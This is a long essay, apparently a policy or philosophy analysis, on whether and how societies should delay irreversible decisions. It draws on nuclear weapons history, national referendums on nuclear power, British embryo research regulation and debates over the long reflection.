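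When the scientists signed their petition, Truman could still have issued a warning or waited. He might have read it and gone ahead with the bombing anyway, since the war was killing people every day and he had reason to want it over quickly. But the petition never reached him, so it could not have changed his mind.

The public learned about the bomb only after its use. *General Summary*, the closing chapter of the official technical account released days later, stated that in a free country the people should debate such questions and decide them through their representatives. Stimson (1947) agreed in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that wide discussion of the decision was "entirely proper". By then, Americans could still decide what to do with nuclear weapons, but not whether to be the first to use them.

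### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima. The United States then had to decide whether to hurry to develop a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, officials expected one such bomb to destroy 100 square miles or more.

The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Oppenheimer chaired it, and eight of its nine members attended, as Glenn Seaborg was abroad. After hearing from the State Department, the military and the commission's intelligence staff, all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wrote that its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" (reproduced in Milestone Documents, *General Advisory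 Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

The committee also answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build the bomb first. The six said that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could respond to a Soviet attack with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi suggested inviting other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. In terms of the table for North and South, they were arguing that being left behind would be much less harmful than people feared.

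It is less clear how firmly the committee meant "no". The six had written that nobody should ever produce a super bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that when Oppenheimer was questioned about this in 1954, he said they had told the commission that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

This decision was more open to argument than the one in 1945. The commission consulted its advisers, the State and Defense Departments and a committee of Congress. The public knew little, although a senator had mentioned the project on television in November. Refusal was technically easy because nobody yet had a workable design, but the Soviet test had made waiting look dangerous.

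On 31 January 1950, Truman met the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission for about seven minutes. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later wrote that Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb and, when his advisers said yes, replied that there was no choice. Truman announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue.

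Truman could have ordered his own scientists to stop, but it is much less certain that he could have prevented a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the United States could have waited safely and caught up after a Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and continued their work. Both men could be right, since waiting might have been safe for the United States without stopping the Soviet Union. In that case, it would have allowed time for negotiation but not guaranteed success.

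### Two public decisions on nuclear power

Austria finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, in 1978. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's government wanted to start it but put the question to a referendum on 5 November. About 50.5 percent voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. The government accepted the result, parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the station never opened.

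Austrians were still able to refuse the plant after the country had spent billions of schillings on it. They had known about the project for years, the government had organised public debates between experts, and every voter had a say. The vote was an imperfect measure of what people thought about nuclear power, because Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no.

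Competition was also a much smaller obstacle for Austria than it had been for Truman, because leaving a power station unused did not put the country at a neighbour's mercy. Austria had to get its electricity elsewhere, partly from a coal-fired station built nearby, and it could not stop neighbouring countries from running reactors, but it could tolerate these drawbacks.

The Dutch government tried a longer discussion, a national debate on energy policy run by an independent steering committee from 1981 to 1984. The committee first collected information and the views of experts and organisations, then held meetings around the country. Its final report in January 1984 found that most people opposed building more nuclear power stations. The government decided in 1985 to build them anyway, and dropped the plan only after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986.

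Dutch people knew about the issue, and many had a chance to speak, but the debate was advisory and the elected government was entitled to reach a different conclusion. The Chernobyl accident had more effect on the policy than three years of discussion. The debate may still have mattered by delaying construction. Because work on the new reactors had not begun when the accident happened, the government could change its plans cheaply.

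## Whether institutions and people are able to deliberate well

The Dutch energy debate had a committee to organise it, but sometimes a country has time to deliberate and no body responsible for doing so. In 1979 an American ethics board concluded that the federal government could in principle fund research on embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Federal rules required the board to review every such project. The board's charter expired before it had approved any, nobody appointed a new board, and the rule blocked funding until Congress repealed it in 1993. Kheriaty, who opposes the research, recounts this history in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, but the dates do not depend on his opinion. No official body was responsible for reviewing such projects for most of those fourteen years, so more time would probably have made no difference.

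A delay can be worthwhile because it gives people time to build the ability to deliberate. A ministry that employs no toxicologists will understand a new pesticide no better after ten years than after one, but if it spends the first two years hiring some, it can make good use of the other eight.

### Testing institutional maturity

Institutional maturity is the ability of a society's institutions to foresee, judge, decide and enforce, and to correct their own mistakes. This ability is too broad to test all at once, but an observer can look for evidence of five narrower abilities.

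| Ability | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Officials described a problem in writing before it arose | Their first paper on the subject followed a scandal |
| Expertise | Staff find errors in an applicant's data without help | Staff copy companies' summaries into their own reports |
| Independence | Members have ruled against the ministers or firms that fund them, and kept their posts | Members come from the firms they regulate and go back to them |
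| Enforcement | Inspectors find violations themselves, and the violators stop | Inspectors learn of violations from newspapers |
| Correction of error | Officials have reversed their own decisions in time to limit the harm | A rule stays in force after its authors agree that it is out of date |

All this evidence concerns what people have done, whereas a statute or a budget shows only that they could act. Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another. For example, expert inspectors are of little use if a minister can overrule them whenever a company complains. Irreversible decisions are the hardest cases to judge because they are rare. Most institutions have no record of making them, so an observer has to extrapolate from smaller decisions.

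### British embryo research since 1978

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. No country had a law on IVF at the time. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* cites the historian Duncan Wilson, who found that the British public was excited at first and later became more critical. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend a policy.

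*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the committee's work from government files released in 2016. The committee met eighteen times in under twenty-one months and spent the whole of 9 November 1983 on embryo research. Members began that day with a count of the letters they had received. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. People who write letters are no more representative than those who came to the open meetings of "GM Nation?", but members could see from the count how much resistance a permissive law might meet.

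The committee's staff had prepared a list of questions and reminded members that they had agreed to ask how much protection an embryo should have, rather than when life begins, which was partly a matter of belief. Research might have to stop five or six days after fertilisation, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb, after eleven or twelve days, when implantation finishes, or after fourteen days. The staff also warned that a technical breakthrough could overturn a limit based on how long laboratories could keep an embryo alive. In another paper, they considered the future possibility of stem cells, replacement organs and cloning, more than a decade before Dolly the sheep was born.

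The committee chose a limit of fourteen days, which is about when the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. Before then, according to BioNews' *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, the embryo has no trace of a nervous system and so cannot suffer. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that an American report had proposed the same limit in 1979. Seven of the sixteen members dissented on research, with three opposing all research on embryos and four opposing only the creation of embryos for research.

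The committee reported in 1984, and Parliament took six years to turn its recommendations into law. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 in favour of Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. That year two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that the later regulator could build on. The government published its plans in 1987, while researchers and patients explained to MPs what the research was for, such as detecting inherited diseases. In April 1990 the government offered MPs a choice between a ban and allowing research on embryos up to fourteen days old. Voting without party instructions, MPs chose research by 364 to 193.

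An early vote would probably have produced a ban, so the delay changed the result. It is less clear that better arguments changed it. Supporters of research had organised an effective campaign, and the 1987 general election had replaced some MPs. According to BioEdge, Warnock told an interviewer that the proposal got through Parliament only because it set a limit of a definite number of days.

Embryo research continued during the twelve-year delay. Parliament could still have banned it in 1990, but anyone who believes that destroying an embryo kills a human being would think the delay did terrible harm.

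Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and made it a crime to keep an embryo in a laboratory past the 14-day limit. Every research project on human embryos needs a licence. The biologist Kathy Niakan had to apply for one in 2015 to edit the genes of embryos, as *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* describes. China had no comparable barrier when He Jiankui edited embryos three years later.

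Mitochondrial donation was a harder test of the system, because the children would pass the change on. In 2008 Parliament amended the Act so that ministers could later permit the technique by regulation. The HFEA had scientists review its safety several times and consulted the public in 2012, before Parliament voted in 2015. The HFEA gave a Newcastle clinic the first licence in 2017 and approves patients one by one. In July 2025 the clinic's doctors reported eight births. Opponents objected that Britain was crossing a line against heritable changes and that no review could rule out harm later in the children's lives. Eight children are too few and too young to settle the second objection, but because the technique was introduced slowly, few people will suffer if the opponents turn out to be right.

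### What critics object to

Some critics reject the compromise itself. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes two extremes. Some people give an embryo the same moral status as any other human being, so they consider research as wrong on the second day as on the twentieth. Others regard the embryo as a collection of cells that needs no special protection. Neither group has a reason to care about the fourteenth day. The committee reached agreement by finding a rule that people between these extremes could accept for different reasons, but it didn't resolve the underlying disagreement.

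Others doubt that the committee was neutral. BioNews' *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* argues that the government convened it to prevent a ban. Franklin's account gives this some support, since only a small minority of members leaned towards a ban when they met in November 1983. In a lecture published by the HFEA, the former health secretary Frank Dobson called the British system "the envy of scientists and clinicians in many other countries". This praise supports the system's expertise but not its independence, since researchers abroad might also envy a regulator that was too lenient with scientists.

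The system's clearest weakness is in correcting itself. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive almost to the legal limit, so experiments now stop because of the law rather than the limits of technique. In 2023 the HFEA asked the government to modernise the Act. According to an opinion article in PoliticsHome, the government has yet to reply formally, and Parliament has updated the Act only once in 35 years. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA recommended the 28-day limit in 2024, but that only Parliament can adopt it.

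The delay does not come from a lack of foresight. *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* explains that British law forbids treatment with eggs or sperm grown from other cells, a technique still some years off. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, says that no British law covers embryo-like models built from stem cells. The council has been reviewing the 14-day limit with the help of a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people. Its *Public dialogue* lets visitors listen to nine invented conversations, including one between a father and daughter who disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith.

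Warnock defended slow correction. She thought it was too soon to extend the limit when researchers had only just reached it, and BioNews reports her view that the public needed more time to understand the work. She pointed out that the original law had taken six years. A government could justify such a delay if it used the time to consult people, but not if it left its regulator's request unanswered for years.

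### MacAskill's viatopia

The British committee worked on one technology. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill asks what condition a whole society should be in before it makes choices that could set its course indefinitely. He uses the term viatopia, meaning "by way of this place", for a stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. The long reflection would be one form of viatopia, but there could be others.

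MacAskill contrasts the idea with two alternatives. Utopians decide what the ideal society looks like and aim for it. He objects that every generation's utopias have looked repellent to later generations, and he expects ours would too. Popper's piecemeal engineers, whose modern counterparts Kevin Kelly calls "protopians", solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this approach has much in its favour but would fail during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems would arrive together. People would then have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and they could not decide this from an unranked list of urgent problems.

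He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who called things that rational people want whatever else they want "primary goods". Health and freedom of thought are examples. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- enough coordination to avoid war and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the ability to gain from trade
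- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society could have all of these and still end up with a terrible future, so he adds conditions that would help it avoid that. It should keep many different futures possible. Its people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Public deliberation should let better arguments win over time, and decisions should help people achieve what they value as fully as possible. The arrangement should also be hard to overturn.

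MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves a concrete picture of viatopia to later essays. He gives no amounts or priorities, so no one can yet use the list to judge whether a society qualifies. Some items also conflict. Making institutions hard to overturn closes off some futures, and technological capability can raise catastrophic risk. The condition about arguments is the hardest to check, because someone must judge which arguments are better, and people who have been misled will judge badly. Still, the list helps in setting priorities, because a government with wealth and technology that cannot avoid an arms race can see which item it lacks.

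### Wei Dai's "Long Self-Correction"

MacAskill's steering conditions assume that people will deliberate well in the right surroundings. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts it. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that lack of time is not humanity's main problem. He asks what people who want to pause AI would do with the pause. If the purpose is to make AI safer, he replies, there is a deeper problem, which is that humans are not safe either and cannot be trusted to build or oversee powerful AI. The phrase "long reflection" misleads in a similar way, in his view, because it suggests that people only need to think for longer. He lists eight flaws:

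1. People have no workable moral framework, since all the leading theories have serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy.
3. They do not realise how bad they are. One of his examples is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, whose founder said he was trying to do as much good as possible.
4. Morality in practice is a kind of status game, which mostly discourages careful philosophy and strategy.
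5. People strongly want power and status, which they can gain only at others' expense, but they seldom discuss this when planning for the future.
6. Flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding arguments easily lead them astray.
7. They do not understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix many of these flaws even in principle.
8. They underestimate the whole problem and put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making sure that the right people win the AI race.

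Dai chose flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with help from AI. He left out public ignorance and the difficulty of coordinating large groups, though he accepts that both are real.

He bases his hope on history. Over a very long time, people have made progress on these flaws, though he calls that progress mysterious. If they preserve the conditions that allow it and give nobody the power to end it permanently, it may continue until they can justify reshaping the world. This argument is weak because people who do not know what caused the progress cannot be sure which conditions to preserve.

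In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped to popularise the long reflection, said he saw it and the long self-correction as parts of the same process. He was sympathetic but not fully convinced, and was unsure what exactly "humans are bad at philosophy" means. Ord would deal with present dangers first and then reflect, but Dai believes that flawed people cannot make themselves secure until the correction is mostly finished, so they remain exposed in the meantime.

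Another commenter thought that coordination was the real obstacle and that some of the flaws might be useful. For example, people defer to institutions for reasons partly unrelated to the quality of their work, and the institutions might collapse without that deference.

The Warnock committee is evidence against the strongest reading of Dai's first flaw. Its members shared no moral theory, yet they produced a rule that has lasted for decades. But Parliament can change that rule, and Dai is worried about irreversible choices, for which a workable compromise may not be good enough.

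### Scoring readiness

If maturity consists of separate abilities, researchers can try to score countries on them. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) does this for one narrow possibility, that AI systems might become able to feel pleasure or suffering, without estimating how likely that is. It scores 30 countries and the European Union from 0 to 100 in six categories and takes a weighted average, on which the United Kingdom ranked first.

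| Category | What it covers | Weight | UK score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Laws that could accommodate claims about AI's moral status | 20% | 55 | 11.00 |
| Institutions | Work on the question by government, researchers and civil society | 15% | 35 | 5.25 |
| Research | Freedom and capacity to study consciousness | 15% | 70 | 10.50 |
| Professions | Guidance and training in medicine, law, media and technology | 20% | 20 | 4.00 |
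| Public discourse | Quality of media coverage and public debate | 15% | 40 | 6.00 |
| Adaptive capacity | Flexibility in handling new problems | 15% | 75 | 11.25 |

These contributions add up to 48. The published score is 49 because Rost calculated it before rounding the categories. That score puts the United Kingdom at the "partially prepared" level (40 to 59), and no score was above that range. The average was 33. Rost gave policy and the professions more weight because he thinks action is most directly needed there, but the ranking hardly changed when he weighted all six categories equally.

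Language models produced the scores from written criteria, and reviewers then corrected them. Repeated runs sometimes produced widely different scores. The Netherlands ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, enough to move it between levels. No independent experts scored the countries blind, and Rost runs the organisation that created the index. He acknowledges these limits and calls the index preliminary. His data do not support all of his summary. He calls research "universally the strongest category" and the professions universally the weakest, but in his figures the United Kingdom scored higher on adaptive capacity than on research, and the Netherlands scored lower on institutions than on the professions.

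A bigger problem is that averaging can hide serious gaps. A country with full marks in four categories and zero for both policy and the professions would score 60 and count as "moderately prepared", even though it had no suitable laws and nobody trained to apply them. Rost also tried a geometric average, which penalises such gaps and would give this country zero. The rankings changed little, but only because no real country is so uneven.

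The index also cannot show how institutions would perform. China's score of 35 for institutions was among the highest because it has AI ethics committees, although Rost notes that they focus on security, economic competition and social stability. A similar index of readiness for IVF in 1979 would probably have placed the United States, which had an ethics board and a report, above Britain, which had neither. Eleven years later, Britain had a law and a regulator, and the American board had long been defunct. Scores like these help find gaps, such as untrained doctors and lawyers, but they are a poor basis for predicting who will deliberate well.

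### Whether any society could pass

The highest score in Rost's index is 49, and no society is free of the flaws Dai describes. If every society fails, requiring maturity before a consequential decision would amount to a permanent ban, as would requiring an unattainable consensus.

Under a comparative standard, a society doesn't have to decide what score counts as mature. It considers whether a delay would improve its handling of the decision enough to justify waiting. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of badly mishandling a gene drive if it releases one now, but would have a 4 percent chance after spending three years training inspectors and agreeing on emergency plans with its neighbours. It can weigh that six-point reduction against three years of malaria deaths. If three years would reduce the chance only to 9.5 percent, the country has little reason to wait, though it should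 ask why it would improve so little. Real figures would be hard to estimate, but officials could at least say which preparations they expect to help.

The standard can also be lower when people can reverse a decision, and a fair hearing can be enough. This is the main reason the British system could begin work before it was complete.

Countries can also compare themselves with one another. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research and keep them for up to 14 days. Britain has allowed this since 1990, so Dutch legislators could study decades of experience under a similar rule. More than a dozen countries now use the 14-day limit, but their agreement is weak evidence that the limit is right if they copied it from one another. Even the most capable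 country may be too poorly prepared for an irreversible decision, so a comparison that shows whether waiting would help still leaves open whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who could certify a society's maturity

Dai's third and eighth flaws lead to another objection. People who overestimate their competence will also overestimate their maturity, so the societies least fit to decide may be the most confident that they are ready.

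The objection is strongest against a society that examines only itself. Outsiders can test an institution without relying on its own assessment. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, invented a company and obtained a genuine licence for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days. The commission then tightened its checks. Nuclear regulators also invite teams of foreign experts, organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency, to review their work. Institutions can also publish forecasts for others to score. An institution does not already have to be wise to use these methods, because people can often see that a rule has failed even if they could not have designed a good one.

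Letting outsiders judge whether a society is ready to decide also has dangers. Colonial powers long claimed that the peoples they ruled were not ready to govern themselves. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that inadequate preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". An African government would have reason to be suspicious if European experts told it that it was too immature to decide about gene drives. It is safer for outsiders to publish their findings and leave the decision to the people who must live with it, including those in neighbouring countries that a release would reach.

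Outside checks also fail when everyone has the same blind spot. Dai describes flaws of humanity in general, and there is no one outside humanity to check for them. A commenter on his post suggested that keeping mistakes small and slow enough to survive and correct is an easier goal than improving people. Collingridge gives similar advice. Both approaches work only when people can undo a mistake, but in those cases they work even for a society that misjudges its own maturity.

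## How long moral reflection would take and whether it would end in agreement

Some philosophers want humanity to spend a period, which they call the long reflection, working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. A society can correct a bad pesticide rule after a few years, but it could not call back self-copying probes that had already left for other galaxies.

### Where the long reflection fits

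In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord makes moral reflection the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It then reflects on which future would be best, and only afterwards tries to bring that future about, for example by settling other star systems.

Humanity has to secure itself against existential catastrophe before it begins a long moral reflection, because reflection takes time. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have about a 58 percent chance of surviving 300 years of reflection and about one chance in 80 million of surviving 10,000 years. To keep the total risk over 10,000 years down to 1 percent, people would have to cut the yearly risk to about one in a million.

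In passages that MichaelA collects in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), Ord writes that life and progress in most areas would go on during the long reflection, without everyone taking up philosophy. People would hold back only from acts that could lock in much of the future. They could take such an act without a complete moral theory, as long as they were confident enough about the broad shape of what they were aiming for.

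In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill adds the conditions that many different cultures exist side by side and that people can migrate fairly freely between them, because where people move gives some evidence of which societies are better to live in. He also thinks that no culture should become strong enough to conquer the others, and that people in political office should not lie or brainwash.

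### The lengths people have proposed

EA Forum's entry on the long reflection lists proposals that run from centuries to millions of years. The reasons for them are brief.

| Who | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, interview of January 2018 | 10,000 years | Humanity may last for billions of years |
| MacAskill, interview of September 2018 | Perhaps a million years | Earth may have up to a billion years left, and the stars 100 trillion |
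| Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Settling space may be irreversible and immensely important |
| Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years | Philosophical problems are very hard |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more | The Renaissance took centuries, and settling other galaxies would take millions of years anyway |

MacAskill bases his figures on how much time humanity can spare, comparing the decision to choosing a career. If a billion-year future were an 80-year life, 10,000 years would be about seven hours and a million years would be about a month. Both look reasonable for a career choice, but the comparison doesn't show whether either would be long enough to answer the moral questions.

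Nobody has a good estimate of how long moral reflection would take. Ord at least offers a historical comparison, the Renaissance. It shows that people can sustain an intellectual effort for centuries, but it did not settle what is ultimately valuable, so it doesn't show that centuries would be enough.

### The argument for waiting

MacAskill's case, as he put it in the 2018 interviews, comes down to five steps:

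1. Thoughtful people in the past held moral views, with great confidence, that now seem abominable. Aristotle devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery, because he thought some people could not live well without it.
2. People today are probably making mistakes of the same size.
3. Some future decisions could spread such a mistake across many worlds, or make it permanent.
4. More reflection would uncover at least some of the mistakes, and people would act on what they found.
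5. Waiting costs very little compared with what is at stake.

The stakes are very large on the figures MacAskill (2025) uses for illustration in *Better Futures*. He supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that a future in which it survives would be only 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Removing the danger would then add 2 percent of the best future's value (20 percent of 10 percent), while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (80 percent of 90 percent). The 10 percent is a judgement about futures nobody has seen, and MacAskill had earlier put it below 1 percent.

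The claim that waiting is cheap needs more care. Waiting 10,000 years uses up only 0.001 percent of a billion-year future. But suppose that staying on one planet exposes humanity to a yearly risk of one in a million, which spreading out would have removed. Over 10,000 years that adds up to a 1 percent chance of losing everything, a thousand times the cost in time. The wait would still pay if reflection made the future more than about 1 percent better. (The people who die in the meantime also lose something, which this sum leaves out.)

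The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. It works if reflection reliably improves decisions even slightly; otherwise, the other steps give no reason to wait. The history in the first step is weaker support than it looks. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much progress against cruelty and discrimination happened because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements, which chickens and people who don't exist yet cannot do. They also note that people today learned their values from the history they are judging, so they would tend to see it as progress wherever it had led.

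*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, defends the fourth step. It argues that anyone who doubts that more reflection would help should presumably want less, since it would be a strange coincidence if people already reflected exactly the right amount. This is a fair reply to someone who objects to a few more years of moral philosophy, but it is less convincing as a defense of the whole long reflection, which would also require institutions that restrain everyone.

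Even if all five steps hold, they are no reason to leave moral questions for later. MichaelA quotes Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing suffering on a vast scale, as observing that careful, modest altruists would be in charge during a long reflection, so most bad futures would already have been avoided. Gloor worries more about futures that go wrong before such people have any control.

### How to stop everyone from acting

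The economist Robin Hanson thinks the proposal is "spectacularly bad" (Hanson, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, 2021). His main objection is that a world government would need very intrusive powers to prevent anyone from making an irreversible change for centuries. People who grew up under such a government might come to see a static world as the ideal. If ending the period required broad agreement, a minority could then keep it going forever.

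Ord's supporters can answer that he wants to forbid only a few acts. The strength of this answer depends on which acts he would forbid. Inspectors at launch sites could enforce a ban on interstellar probes. But a government that also tried to prevent gradual lock-in, which happens through small, reversible steps, would have to supervise nearly everything. Only the narrow ban avoids Hanson's objection, and it would not prevent gradual lock-in.

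A treaty could reduce the risk that the period of reflection never ends by requiring broad agreement to extend the ban rather than to lift it. The ban would then lapse if people did nothing, but any group eager to end it could block an extension.

Felix Stocker asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) why anybody would keep to such an arrangement. A group that believed the first settlers would control the galaxy would have a selfish reason to go early, and others would go early for fear of that group. Stocker concludes that if everyone knew this, the chance of completing the reflection would be zero. He overstates the case, since states do keep some agreements they could profit from breaking, usually when others would notice in time to respond. But even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of someone breaking the agreement were one in 10,000 per year, it would have a 97 percent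 chance of lasting 300 years and only a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000.

He also thinks it unfair to ask 500 generations to give up what they want for the sake of descendants more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. This objection is strong if those generations have to live without new medicine or economic growth, but much weaker if they give up only other galaxies, which hardly any of them could have reached.

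### Choices that cannot wait for the reflection

Stocker doubts that humanity can make itself safe first and decide what it values later, as the plan assumes. Ending the threat of nuclear war might take a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill imagines that the people who reflect may have enhanced their own minds. But the main questions the long reflection is supposed to answer include whether to have a world government and whether to change human nature. People could therefore make these decisions before the reflection begins.

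Ord partly accepts this. In passages MichaelA quotes, he says that protecting humanity's potential means locking in a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe, which conflicts with his aim of locking in as little as possible. He would accept a little lock-in to prevent more, and suggests making the commitment very hard to overturn but not absolute, as many constitutions do. He also acknowledges that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is safe, and wants people to work on those alongside the work on safety.

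With these concessions, the three stages no longer follow one another neatly. The remaining advice, which applies from now on, is to prefer safety measures that later generations could undo. A treaty under which several states inspect one another's warheads would meet that standard much better than a world government with its own army. Dai's objection that flawed people cannot make themselves secure applies to this advice too.

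### Whether a standstill would make people think worse

Another objection is that people reason well partly because they suffer when they don't. Armies that misunderstand the enemy lose, and companies that misjudge their customers go bankrupt. If a long reflection ended war, growth and expansion, ideas might spread because they were enjoyable to believe, or because those who rejected them lost their friends. Without growth, one group could gain only at another's expense, so people would have more reason to use moral arguments against their rivals. Japan restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, and critics see no great intellectual advance as a result.

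One case proves little, and the objection is aimed at a harsher plan than Ord's, since he expects science and the economy to continue. But part of it applies to his plan too. Nobody can test a moral conclusion the way engineers test a bridge, and long chains of untested reasoning are fragile. If each step of a twenty-step argument has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is about 36 percent. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* gives this kind of reason for trying things out, and would let moral reflection and expansion into space happen at the same time.

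Trying things out helps with some moral questions. In MacAskill's plan, migration is meant to test how well societies treat people, because people would leave a society that treated them badly. The test is imperfect, since a society could attract migrants by living off its neighbours, and MacAskill's rule against any one culture becoming dominant might force the most attractive country to close its borders. Experiments on Earth would still be safer than learning by expanding into space, because no one could correct a colony in another galaxy.

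Stocker similarly argues that philosophers' thinking depends on the circumstances they live in. Thucydides wanted to write a history that would last for all time, but he could write it only because he had lived through a particular war. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and philosophers of the long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. This seems right, and it's a reason to include many different societies in the reflection.

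### Why reflection might not end in agreement

In 2018 MacAskill said that if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would suspect that there was no fact of the matter. By 2025 he and Moorhouse considered widespread convergence unlikely. They require most people with power to arrive at the correct moral view and to want to act on it. Wanting to act on it is a separate condition because someone may suspect, for example, that after endless reflection they would think it wrong to favour their partner over strangers, and still buy their partner a birthday present.

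People already agree that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any aim, so we can learn little from this agreement about what people ultimately want. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied desires would both like to cure malaria. If they could redesign minds, the first might choose a state of constant bliss with hardly any desires, which would be nearly worthless to the second.

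Forethought's essay compares reflection to walking. People who leave the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whichever way they went. If two of them set off in directions that differ by only five degrees, they are less than a metre apart after ten metres but 14 kilometres apart after a hundred miles.

Two philosophers could agree about nearly everything and still consider each other's best future a disaster, because a small difference in moral theory can greatly change how they value a future population. Totalists judge a population by its total welfare. Philosophers who accept a critical-level view count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a billion people each have a welfare of 5. These lives add 5 billion to the value of the world under totalism, but subtract 5 billion under the critical-level view, because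 each falls 5 short of the threshold.

If moral realism is right, and some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, people could converge on the moral truth. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that most people would find that truth strange, even alien. People might learn it and not care. If believing it would force them to care, they might prefer not to find out, much as some people avoid hearing about charities.

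If there are no such truths, people can still ask what they would value after reflecting in the way they think best, but they would have to choose how to reflect. Someone who trusts strong intuitions and someone who gives them up for a simpler theory may never agree, even if neither makes a mistake. A commenter on Dai's essay doubts that even one person's preferred way of reflecting would lead to what that person really means by ethics.

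Past convergence does not settle whether moral reflection would end in agreement. Liberal values have spread widely, but perhaps only because the countries that held them industrialised early and won wars, or because such values suit industrial economies. People also conform under pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation and the Church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

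It is hard to be confident about any of this, because nobody has observed people reflecting for a thousand years with excellent information. Still, the case against convergence shows that it is unwise to rely on eventual agreement.

### Compromise in place of agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining between people who still disagree. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant, familiar society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Some groups could even share a society. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, a society of people who are both blissful and wise might give each group 80 percent of what it could have hoped for, compared with 50 percent if they divided the galaxies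 equally.

Compromise works less well between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. If two groups value every galaxy equally and see no value in each other's projects, a 60–40 split gives them 60 and 40 percent of the value each would get from having all the galaxies. Both fall far short of MacAskill's standard for a "near-best" future, which is at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible one. The groups may still have very similar outlooks, like two religions that both prize worship but worship different gods.

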